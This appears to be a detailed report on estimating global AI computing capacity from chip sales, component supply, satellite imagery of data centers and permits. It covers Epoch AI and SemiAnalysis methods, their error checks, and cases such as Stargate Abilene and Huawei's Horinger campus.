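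The Hopper figure is a weaker test than it looks, because Epoch AI took Huang's statement into account when it set the price. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a bug that had made the model use higher prices than intended. Fixing it would have pushed the Hopper count above Huang's number, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. It based its Blackwell prices on other evidence, so the 15% error there is a better guide to the method's accuracy.

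### Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves

Google's TPUs need a different approach, because until recently Google kept all of them and rented some out through its cloud business. But Google buys them from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders them from the manufacturer, TSMC. Broadcom earned $20 billion in revenue from AI semiconductors in its 2025 fiscal year. About 65% of that came from custom processors, and Epoch AI attributes roughly 90% of the custom processors to Google, which puts Broadcom's TPU revenue at about $12 billion.

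TPUs have no public price, so Epoch AI builds one from the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and from Broadcom's gross margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPUv7 costs Broadcom about $5,000 to produce. At a gross margin of 60%, Google would pay Broadcom $12,500 for it. Plausible margins range from 50% to 65%, which gives prices from $10,000 to $14,300.

The product mix adds more uncertainty. Google could spend $12 billion on a million TPUv7s at Epoch AI's median price of $12,000 each, or on 2.9 million of the older and smaller v6e at $4,100 each. Neither company says much about the mix, so Epoch AI relies largely on conversations with experts. When it revised the assumed mix and margins in January 2026, its estimate of the TPUs' total computing power rose by 36%, while its estimate of the number of chips rose by only 5%.

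TPU production has grown quickly since then. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Somala and You (2026) estimate that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100e because the newer chips are also faster. The average was 2.5 H100e per chip, slightly above the TPUv7's 2.3, so a faster generation had probably begun to ship, though rounding could explain some of the difference.

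There is no comparable revenue figure for Amazon's Trainium chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes the Trainium estimates as the ones the institute is least confident in. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, after inferring that two large data centers held about a million and guessing what share of the fleet that was. A month later Amazon disclosed a total of 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted that number.

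### From components to chips

Companies can make fewer AI chips when they are short of silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or the advanced packaging that joins a chip's parts.

SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model* reconciles these limits with a separate count of shipments. A gap between the two figures is an early sign of a shortage. The model covers more than 85 chips from 22 vendors, with history from 2021 and forecasts to 2030, and assigns the chips to more than 60 buyers.

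Epoch AI has published a similar calculation for the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. For memory, the formula is:

memory spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

The packaging yield is the share of packages that work. It belongs in the formula because a failed package takes its memory with it.

An analyst can use the formula in reverse to estimate the most chips the memory supply allows. The memory maker Micron put the world market for HBM at $35 billion in 2025. At $15 per gigabyte, that comes to 2.3 billion gigabytes. Nvidia's B300, an upgraded Blackwell chip, has 288 gigabytes, so there was enough memory for 8.1 million B300s, ignoring packaging losses. HBM prices range from about $10 to $20 per gigabyte, which puts the limit between 6.1 and 12.2 million. The choice of chip matters as much as the price, because the B200 has only 192 gigabytes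 and the same memory at $15 would be enough for 12.2 million B200s.

Packaging capacity also limits chip production. According to industry reports, TSMC could package 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a month at the end of 2025. If capacity grew steadily, TSMC could have packaged 600,000 to 690,000 wafers over 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips took up 377,000 of them.

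Epoch AI uses these limits mainly to check the chip counts it derived from revenue. It calculates the components those chips required and compares them with the supply. In the first quarter of 2025, the four designers' chips would have used 99% of the world's packaging capacity, so Epoch AI's counts for that period can't be much too high unless it also underestimated the capacity. The test is less informative when there is spare capacity, and it can't detect a count that is too low. JP Morgan's estimate of Nvidia's packaging use in 2024 provides some outside support, at 192,000 wafers against Epoch AI's 187,000. The two differ more on Google's use in 2025, which JP Morgan put at 96,000 wafers and Epoch AI at 81,000, perhaps because JP Morgan counts everything that Broadcom orders.

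The limiting component also changes. By the end of 2025, the four designers used 84% of packaging capacity but 97% of the HBM supply. Over the whole year, they used about 10% of the most advanced silicon wafers. A forecast based on packaging alone would have been accurate for early 2025 but too high for the end of the year.

Component data also cover unsold chips, which do not appear in revenue or in estimates of sales or ownership. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which it probably meant to sell in China once it had permission. Export controls had earlier left it with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s.

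### Huawei and other Chinese designers

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by comparing other analysts' figures and choosing among them. For 2024, most analysts put 910B output at 400,000 to 450,000 chips, although the Financial Times reported only 200,000. Estimates for 2025 vary more. SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the 910B and 653,000 of the 910C, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department gave a total of 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely in China, and Huawei had also been using processed silicon from TSMC and imported memory.

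Epoch AI settled on about 200,000 of the 910B and 600,000 of the 910C, mainly because SemiAnalysis had published far more detail than the others. It converts these to 530,000 H100e for 2025, with a 90% interval from 450,000 to 620,000. This interval looks too narrow, because Bernstein's figures amount to just under 400,000 H100e at Epoch AI's own conversion rates. The conversion is also uncertain, because Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for the 910C and Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit speed.

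Memory exports give some idea of how many AI chips Chinese companies could build. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent about 7 million stacks of HBM to China in December 2024, just before American export controls took effect. Huawei's 910B uses four stacks, so that month's shipments were enough for up to 1.75 million of them. Other Chinese companies also needed memory, so Huawei's share could have been much smaller.

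Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, publishes its unit sales, which totaled 117,436 in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts an estimated 7,200 small chips for other devices, which leaves about 110,000 AI chips. At 0.26 H100e each, those equal about 29,000 H100e.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI assigns every TPU sold through 2025 to Google, every Trainium chip to Amazon and every Ascend chip to Chinese companies. Nvidia has many more customers, and many of its chips reach them through server manufacturers.

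Epoch AI begins with what Nvidia tells investors. For most of 2025, about half of Nvidia's data center revenue came from "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, slightly over half came from "hyperscalers", a group that also includes Meta. The second figure is almost the same as the first but covers one more company, so the large buyers' share had fallen.

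Epoch AI relies on financial analysts to divide this half among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Data center products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so Microsoft's share of data center revenue was about 21%.

Large buyers pay less per chip, so their share of the chips is larger than their share of the revenue. If buyers with half the market get a discount *d*, multiplying their revenue share by (1 − 0.5*d*) ÷ (1 − *d*) gives their share of the chips. Discounts of 5% to 10% give factors of 1.03 to 1.06. Microsoft's 21% revenue share corresponds to 567,000 of the 2.7 million Hoppers sold in 2024, and the correction raises that estimate to between 580,000 and 600,000. The research firm Omdia estimated 485,000, but its total for all buyers was also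 lower.

Capital spending provides a rough check on these estimates. Meta's capital spending was $72 billion in 2025, much more than the year before. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of Nvidia's revenue, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of its spending while it was rapidly expanding its AI data centers. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13%. The adjustment is reasonable, but it is one of several that rest on judgment. The evidence is weakest for 2025, because the analysts' estimates of each company's share date from 2024 and early 2025. That is also the year that matters most, since Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024.

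CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, is easier to estimate because it publishes its power capacity and has published its number of chips. Epoch AI bases its estimate for xAI on its own estimates of the company's data centers.

The table combines Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, when its world total was about 20 million H100e. The last row is the remainder of that total.

| Owner | H100e (millions) | Share of world total |
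|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 9 | 46% |
| Chinese companies (official purchases and Huawei) | 1.1 | Just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Everyone else | 3.4 | 17% |

The five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the total, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google's lead comes from its TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the combined capacity of those TPUs at almost 4 million H100e, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. These figures measure ownership, and Google's AI laboratory uses only part of what Google owns.

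The Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI separately estimated that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Adding these smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share to between 7% and 14%. The range is wide because nobody records these sales directly. Customs data provide indirect evidence. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade figures that suggest $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia, which would be 120,000 H100s at $25,000 each.

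Juniewicz and You (2026) find in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI counts more than 10 million H100e sold in 2025, so this trend implies sales of at least 25 million more in 2026 and a world total of about 45 million by the end of the year. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* a higher growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, but that rate is for all the chips in existence rather than each quarter's sales, and it covers the period since 2022, including a surge in 2023.

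Epoch AI attributes ownership informally, by asking which company controls the chips, but deals involving outside investors also make the answer less obvious. Anthropic used to rent its TPUs from Google, but it has ordered $21 billion of them from Broadcom. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spoke of one gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to about 600,000 TPUv7s, or 10% to 20% of the year's production. SemiAnalysis had reported that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom, working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, closed a first tranche of $35 billion in June 2026 for Anthropic's gigawatt.

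### Deployment lag

A chip is sold some time before it is put to use. Epoch AI explains that chipmakers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The assembler then has to build and ship the server, and the owner has to install it in a data center with enough power.

The best-documented case is CoreWeave, which told investors in early 2025 that about three months passed between buying chips and earning revenue from them. Epoch AI uses a lag of one quarter for the first half of that year and shortens it to about five weeks by the last quarter. The five-week figure rests partly on CoreWeave's deployment of more than 50,000 Blackwell chips within weeks of getting access to a finished site, and partly on an argument that the company would not leave billions of dollars of chips in storage. But companies order chips well in advance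 and may have to store them if buildings are late. CoreWeave reported delays in the third quarter.

Because sales are growing so fast, even a short lag affects a large part of the world's chips. Suppose that companies bought 10 million H100e in 2025 and that sales grew steadily at 2.5-fold a year. The effect on the total of 20 million at the end of the year would be:

| Lag | Sold but not yet running (millions of H100e) | Share of total |
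|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 1.5 | 7% |
| One quarter | 3.4 | 17% |
| Two quarters | 6.1 | 31% |

The lag also makes owners harder to compare. Epoch AI counts most companies' chips when they are sold but xAI's mostly when they start operating, so it probably underestimates xAI's share somewhat.

### What H100-equivalents leave out

All these totals are based on peak 8-bit speed, which is only one of the properties that make a chip useful. The H100 and the H200 have the same peak speed, so each counts as one H100e, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. Epoch AI estimates that the extra memory adds about $4,000 to the price.

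Memory matters most when a model generates text. The chips store intermediate results for all the earlier text so that they don't have to process it again for every new token. These results take up more memory as the text gets longer, and they become very large for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps and keep returning to the same material. SemiAnalysis explains that such work can fill the chips' high-bandwidth memory, so operators have to move some of the results to slower memory and send others between groups of chips. Faster arithmetic does little to help with these transfers.

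For this reason, Epoch AI introduced a second measure, the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as by FLOP/s (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The choice of measure greatly affects estimated growth. Using the index and chip sales data, Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

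Dividing the first number by the second shows that the average H100e of capacity could do almost 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier, probably because newer systems have more memory and faster links between chips. Nvidia now sells most of its Blackwells in racks that connect 72 of them. A company whose fleet doubled in H100e over that year may therefore have more than tripled the number of agents it could run, if its chips improved as much as the average. The result depends on the kind of work the index represents, and it would not apply to pre-training, where chips spend much more of their time on arithmetic.

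## Estimating data center capacity from satellite images and permits

Chip sales give a world total and a rough list of owners, but data centers provide evidence of where the chips are and when they start running, which sales don't show. A site for tens of thousands of AI chips takes a year or more to build, needs permits, and produces so much heat that most owners install large cooling equipment outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI uses this evidence to estimate the power and computing capacity of individual sites. Its public database covered 99 sites at the end of November 2026.

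### Finding and recognizing a site

Epoch AI hears of most sites through news reports, company announcements, social media posts and other organizations' databases. These sources often give only a county or a town. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers scanned satellite images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers also came across new sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

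From above, an AI data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI identifies one by its cooling equipment, backup generators and substation, which other buildings seldom have together. The cooling units are usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, placed on the roof or beside the walls. AI data centers need many of them because their chips are densely packed. A rack of 72 GB200 chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common rack in other data centers, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Backup generators are narrower boxes without fans, in rows along the building. The substation is typically a gray lot with transformers and cables, though it may be indoors in China and in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists says that a large building with only trucks and loading areas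 around its edges is probably a warehouse.

Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are frequent but coarse. They are detailed enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. To count the fans on a cooling unit, an analyst needs images with pixels 30 centimeters across or smaller, and usually has to buy them. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer.

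Permits add details that the images don't show. Besides backup generators, an air permit may cover gas turbines, which some AI sites use as their main source of power, and cooling towers, which release fine particles in their spray. Local tax agreements and grid operators' lists of expected new customers sometimes describe a project before construction begins. But analysts can't rely on documents alone. The Federation of American Scientists found that company announcements about Colossus, xAI's site in Memphis, and about a data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates did not match satellite images.

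### From cooling equipment to power

Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so a building's cooling capacity is a guide to its IT power. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical relationships between a unit's capacity and the features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. Different types of equipment need different relationships. The power estimate then follows from two formulas:

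IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is more than 1 because it allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. It is less than the peak PUE because the cooling units don't have to remove all the heat produced by the facility's electricity.

One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit document lists the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. An industry convention equates three gallons per minute with 4,396 watts of cooling, so the permit figure converts to 211.7 megawatts, less than 1% above the model's result.

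This agreement is impressive, but it concerns the heat the towers could remove under standard conditions, not the electricity the servers use. With an overhead factor of 1 to 1.2, the towers could support 175 to 210 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's entry for the site gives each building only 79 megawatts, so treating the 210.5 megawatts as IT power would overestimate the building by a factor of more than 2.5. Google may have installed spare towers, or it may run them well below their nominal capacity. Epoch AI warns that a unit's actual capacity can be twice or half the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it.

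Epoch AI also has to decide when each building began to operate. It assumed that Omaha's first building was running in April 2024 because the roof had been complete for six months and the equipment around it for five. Elsewhere it checks whether parked cars have replaced construction trucks. Moving fans are better evidence. They show up in images because many satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning blade leaves colored traces.

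### From power to chips

Once an estimator knows a site's IT power and the type of chip, the number of chips follows:

chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead accounts for the other parts of each server, such as its ordinary processors and network connections. The IT overhead adds equipment outside the servers, such as the switches between them. Epoch AI takes both from Nvidia's designs for the GB200, at 1.53 and 1.14. SemiAnalysis lists the chip's own power as 1,200 watts. For 100 megawatts of IT power, the calculation is:

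1. Each chip needs 1,200 × 1.53 × 1.14 = 2,093 watts of IT power.
2. The site can run 100,000,000 ÷ 2,093 = 47,800 chips.
3. Each chip peaks at 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is 2.53 times the H100's 1,979 trillion.
4. The site's capacity is 47,800 × 2.53, or about 121,000 H100e.

With a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole facility would need 140 megawatts.

Nvidia's data sheets make it easy to overestimate a chip's speed by a factor of two. Nvidia lists 720,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for a rack of 72 chips, or 10,000 trillion per chip. That speed assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips some of the arithmetic. Epoch AI halves the figure because, as far as it knows, most leading developers don't use sparsity in training. The name "GB200" can also cause errors, because Nvidia uses it for a module with two GPUs, but people in the industry who mention 50,000 GB200s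 usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

Outsiders often don't know which chips are in a building. In that case, Epoch AI assumes that they resemble what the owner bought a quarter earlier, which for a Google site that opened in early 2026 means a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7 chips. This assumption greatly affects the capacity estimate. Omaha's three buildings have 79 megawatts each, but Epoch AI estimates that the first holds 40,000 H100e, the second 48,000 and the third 111,000, because Google filled them at different times. An earlier version of its database listed 108,000 H100e for the first two buildings together instead of 88,000, with the same power.

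Epoch AI made a larger correction of this kind to its estimate for a Huawei data center in Wuhu, China. *AI data centers updates* records that on November 6, 2026, Epoch cut the site's estimated capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while the power estimate changed only from 199 to 197 megawatts. Epoch had assumed that the site contained about 100,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, and in the new estimate it replaced most of them with a mixture of other types, including Nvidia's H20. A site's H100e figure is therefore less reliable than its power figure, unless the owner has disclosed the chips.

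### How accurate the power estimates are

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its model was almost exactly right in both. For other sites, it can compare the model's predictions only with less certain values, such as the IT power implied by a reported number of chips. The predictions fall between 77% and 118% of these values.

These results probably make the model look better than it is, because Epoch AI tuned it partly on the same reference data. The largest error was greater before the tuning. A stricter test would use sites that weren't used to build the model. Epoch AI's broader assessment is less favorable and probably more realistic. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that means an 80% chance that the true figure is between 71 and 140 megawatts. If the errors follow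 a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 90% interval would extend a factor of about 1.5 in each direction, much narrower than the factor of 3 for the best-graded estimates of training compute.

Epoch AI compares different kinds of evidence where they exist. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has eight buildings, which Crusoe developed and Oracle filled with chips. Epoch AI compared six estimates of total facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. Some came from direct reports of the site's power capacity and others from Epoch AI's cooling and chip models. Epoch AI chose 147 megawatts, which at a PUE of 1.4 means 105 megawatts of IT power per building.

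In September 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts in total, or 103 megawatts each. Compared with that figure, Epoch AI's estimate was only 2% too high, whereas the highest of the six estimates would have been about 32% too high. The test was not entirely blind, because Crusoe had already reported 103 megawatts per building, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes. The chip formula gives 49,200 GB200s for 103 megawatts, close to the 50,000 that Epoch AI had expected Building 1 to hold.

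The dates are harder to establish. On September 30, 2025, Crusoe announced that the first two buildings, which make up the site's first phase, were live. A satellite image from four days earlier showed trucks and construction equipment still beside Building 2. Epoch AI counted only Building 1 at that point and added Building 2 in December, the completion date given in a state filing. This caution seems justified, because in April 2026 Oracle said 200 megawatts were operational, which is about what two buildings need.

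As of November 2026, Epoch AI lists the whole site as operational, at 824 megawatts and just over a million H100e. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, which make up a quarter of that capacity, so Epoch AI assumed they would take as long to finish as Building 3 had. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which launched the database, forecast that Abilene would pass one gigawatt of total facility power in July 2026. That takes seven buildings at 147 megawatts each, so by Epoch AI's current dates the site reached the mark about four months late.

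### Misidentified cooling, hidden cooling and unknown tenants

The method can fail badly if an analyst mistakes one type of cooling equipment for another. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook a building's air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove far more heat for their size, and its model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers noticed the error because no building of that size could plausibly use so much power, but an error of 30% or 40% would have been much harder to spot. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the first building 369 megawatts of IT power and does not list the cooling model among its evidence.

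Fairwater also shows how much a forecast depends on the owner's plans. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the campus would use 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027, when its fourth building would open. Epoch AI warned that this was more speculative than its other estimates. By May 2026, satellite images showed that Microsoft had regraded the land for nine smaller buildings in place of the original design. Epoch AI now projects 2,263 megawatts of IT power by May 2028, or 2.7 gigawatts for the whole facility at a PUE of 1.2. Its near-term forecast was much more accurate. It had expected the first phase to open in March 2026, and Microsoft announced the opening on April 16.

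Some data centers have little visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one building can contain tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover these buildings, so outsiders have to estimate their capacity from other evidence. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as each rack of chips draws more power.

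Satellite images can't identify the tenant either. The terms of rental deals are often secret, and several tenants may share a site. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus in Memphis, and nothing outside the buildings shows how they divide it. A wrong guess about the tenant can distort the estimate of computing power, because Epoch AI often infers the chips from the company it thinks owns them. In October 2026 Epoch AI named Meta as the speculative owner and user of a large site under construction in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. In the same update it cut the site's projected capacity from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e, now assuming fewer of Nvidia's new Rubin chips and some older B300s.

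### Huawei's Horinger campus

Outside the United States, analysts often have no data center permits to consult, and securities filings are less helpful. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) points out that the largest data center tenant in China doesn't file an annual report with American regulators. Most of the primary sources are in Chinese, and published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

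*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate the capacity of Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the most closely studied Chinese sites. The campus has three zones, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* excludes the northern one from its total because the buildings there lack the cooling capacity that AI chips need. Cottier and Bye conclude that much of the campus is for AI because Huawei's documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

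The timeline relies on small visual clues. In March 2026, one building had its cooling towers, but no water vapor above them, and a crane still stood over the roof, so Epoch AI did not count it as fully operational. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked in front. A third building followed in August, which brought the campus to 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI expected a fourth building to open in late December, which would bring the campus to 216 megawatts. It based that date on a local government notice that construction was complete, and allowed three more months to install the servers.

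Cottier and Bye also give a higher figure, up to 286 megawatts. The difference probably comes from empty racks. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone that contains the campus. Applying this to 286 megawatts gives almost exactly 216. But the New Area has other data centers, and nobody outside Huawei knows whether Huawei's buildings are emptier or fuller than average. If all of Huawei's racks were in use, the three buildings operating in August would have 225 megawatts and 107,000 H100e.

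Cottier and Bye compare Horinger with Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 946 megawatts and 1.11 million H100e in August 2026. Horinger had 18% of that power but only 7% of the computing capacity. American export controls have kept the most advanced chips and manufacturing from Huawei, and its chips deliver less than half as many operations per watt as those in Colossus 2. The uncertainty about empty racks matters little here, because even with full racks Horinger would have had only about 10% of Colossus 2's capacity. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1.48 million H100e, which lowers Horinger's share to 5–6%.

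Horinger is not China's largest AI data center. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another site in Inner Mongolia with 221 megawatts and computing power equivalent to 123,000 H100 chips, but its claim that the technology company ByteDance owns and uses the chips is only a guess. A national comparison would have to include many sites that outsiders know even less about.

### SemiAnalysis's data center model

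SemiAnalysis tracks more than 5,000 data centers outside China in its main model, and in September 2026 it introduced a separate model of more than 1,000 in China. Everlyn and colleagues expect American data centers to have 56 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026 and put China's at more than 24. Their worldwide total is about 111 gigawatts. Epoch AI's 99 sites have 15.7 gigawatts, but the two totals aren't directly comparable because SemiAnalysis includes data centers that don't specialize in AI.

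The SemiAnalysis model tracks each site from the purchase of land to the operation of the chips. Analysts start with property records and permits, then use software to compare successive satellite images and flag new foundations and steel frames. Once a building has a roof, they measure its cooling equipment and generator yards to estimate its design capacity. They also use electricity records, some of which they get through freedom-of-information requests. These records may be the firm's greatest advantage, because they show how much power a site actually uses. Epoch AI's figures are for capacity, and a typical AI data center uses only 60% to 80% of its capacity on average.

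SemiAnalysis then compares its estimates of data center capacity with its estimates of chip shipments. If a company appears to have bought chips that need more power than its data centers can supply, either some of the chips are not yet in use or one of the estimates is wrong. The comparison also helps the firm predict whether power, buildings or chip components will limit growth.

The public can check very little of this. SemiAnalysis offers its customers a breakdown of OpenAI's and Anthropic's power by building, and by training and inference. Nobody can tell from satellite images whether a building is for training or inference, so the split must depend on other information or on assumptions, and only customers can ask which. The firm also scores data center companies on how much of their promised power they deliver each quarter, but readers without access can't score SemiAnalysis's own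 forecasts in the same way. Its customers include large cloud companies, which know the true figures for their own sites and could notice errors there, but they have no obvious reason to report those errors publicly.

The newsletter occasionally publishes data from the model. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) included some in an article on Colossus 2, which said the original Colossus had about 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s. Those chips equal 276,000 H100e at Epoch AI's conversion rates, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 280,000 for the site. They would need about 350 megawatts of IT power at Epoch AI's rates, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give about 300 megawatts for the site. The two groups apparently agree on the chips but either disagree on the power or measure it differently.

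Another public comparison is available for Galaxy, a campus in Inner Mongolia that SemiAnalysis staff toured in September 2026. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) gives the capacity of the first phase as 120 megawatts, and Epoch AI lists the site at 118 megawatts. The match is encouraging, although both figures may come from the same company statement. Tan and colleagues also report that the campus has no central chillers. New cooling designs like this could cause errors in models that estimate power from the features of existing products.

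### Coverage and the growth of the largest sites

Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Across that interval, the sites it has not found or included would hold between about a quarter and more than twice as much capacity as those in the database. The interval is wide partly because the world total is uncertain. Epoch AI takes that total from its chip sales estimates, so errors in them carry over into the coverage figure.

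Before the satellite project, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled more than 500 systems from public reports and captured an estimated 10% to 20% of existing capacity. The project's database of data centers started in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which accounted for about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 it had 86 sites with 44% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A small number of sites can cover this much because AI chips are concentrated in very large data centers.

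The sites missing from Epoch AI's database are probably unlike those in it. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and American ones planned for less than about 100 megawatts. It uses a lower threshold abroad, but most of its sites are American. Anyone who doubled the database's figures to get a world total would therefore assume too many new, large American sites with recent chips.

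The table shows the five largest data centers by IT power at the end of November 2026, with Omaha and Horinger for comparison. The last column is the computing capacity divided by the power.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | Thousand H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019 | 1,240 |
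| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769 | 1,210 |
| Omaha | Google | 237 | 199 | 840 |
| Horinger | Huawei | 170 | 81 | 480 |

New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, because Amazon equips it with its own Trainium chips. The ranking of sites therefore depends on whether they are compared by power or by computing capacity, and even the ranking by power changes quickly. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked New Carlisle first. Outside estimators also disagree about which site reached one gigawatt first.

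Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The newest figures fit that trend, since Colossus had about 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and Colossus 2 had almost 15 times as many 27 months later. The IT power of the largest site has doubled only every ten months. At these rates, computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year and power grows 2.3-fold, so the largest sites get about 1.4 times as many operations from each megawatt as they did a year earlier. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025. Growth may have sped up since then, though that dataset included individual supercomputers, whereas the newer one adds up all the buildings on a campus.

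How far a campus extends is partly a matter of definition. Epoch AI usually groups buildings that are less than ten kilometers apart and have the same operator or chip owner, whether or not a network connects them. SemiAnalysis draws wider boundaries for Google, which can train a model across several campuses. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that SemiAnalysis treats Omaha, Nebraska, and Council Bluffs, Iowa, as one cluster. Epoch AI lists Google's sites there separately, so none of them appears among its five largest campuses. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, together have more than a gigawatt of capacity, including about 500 megawatts for AI.

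## Estimating how much compute each AI company uses

Chip sales show roughly who owns AI chips, and satellite images show where many of them are. Outsiders need further evidence to tell how many chips a particular developer can use, because the leading developers either rent their chips or share a parent company's fleet. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, describes the company's policy as "partnering rather than owning" (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). Anthropic does the same. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*), but it spent only $482 million on property and equipment (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex*).

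How much compute Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division, can use depends on how their parent companies divide up their chips. Both parents also use large numbers of chips to recommend content and choose advertisements. SpaceXAI's compute was once the easiest to estimate because it used almost all the capacity in its parent's data centers, but in 2026 SpaceX began renting some of that capacity to competitors.

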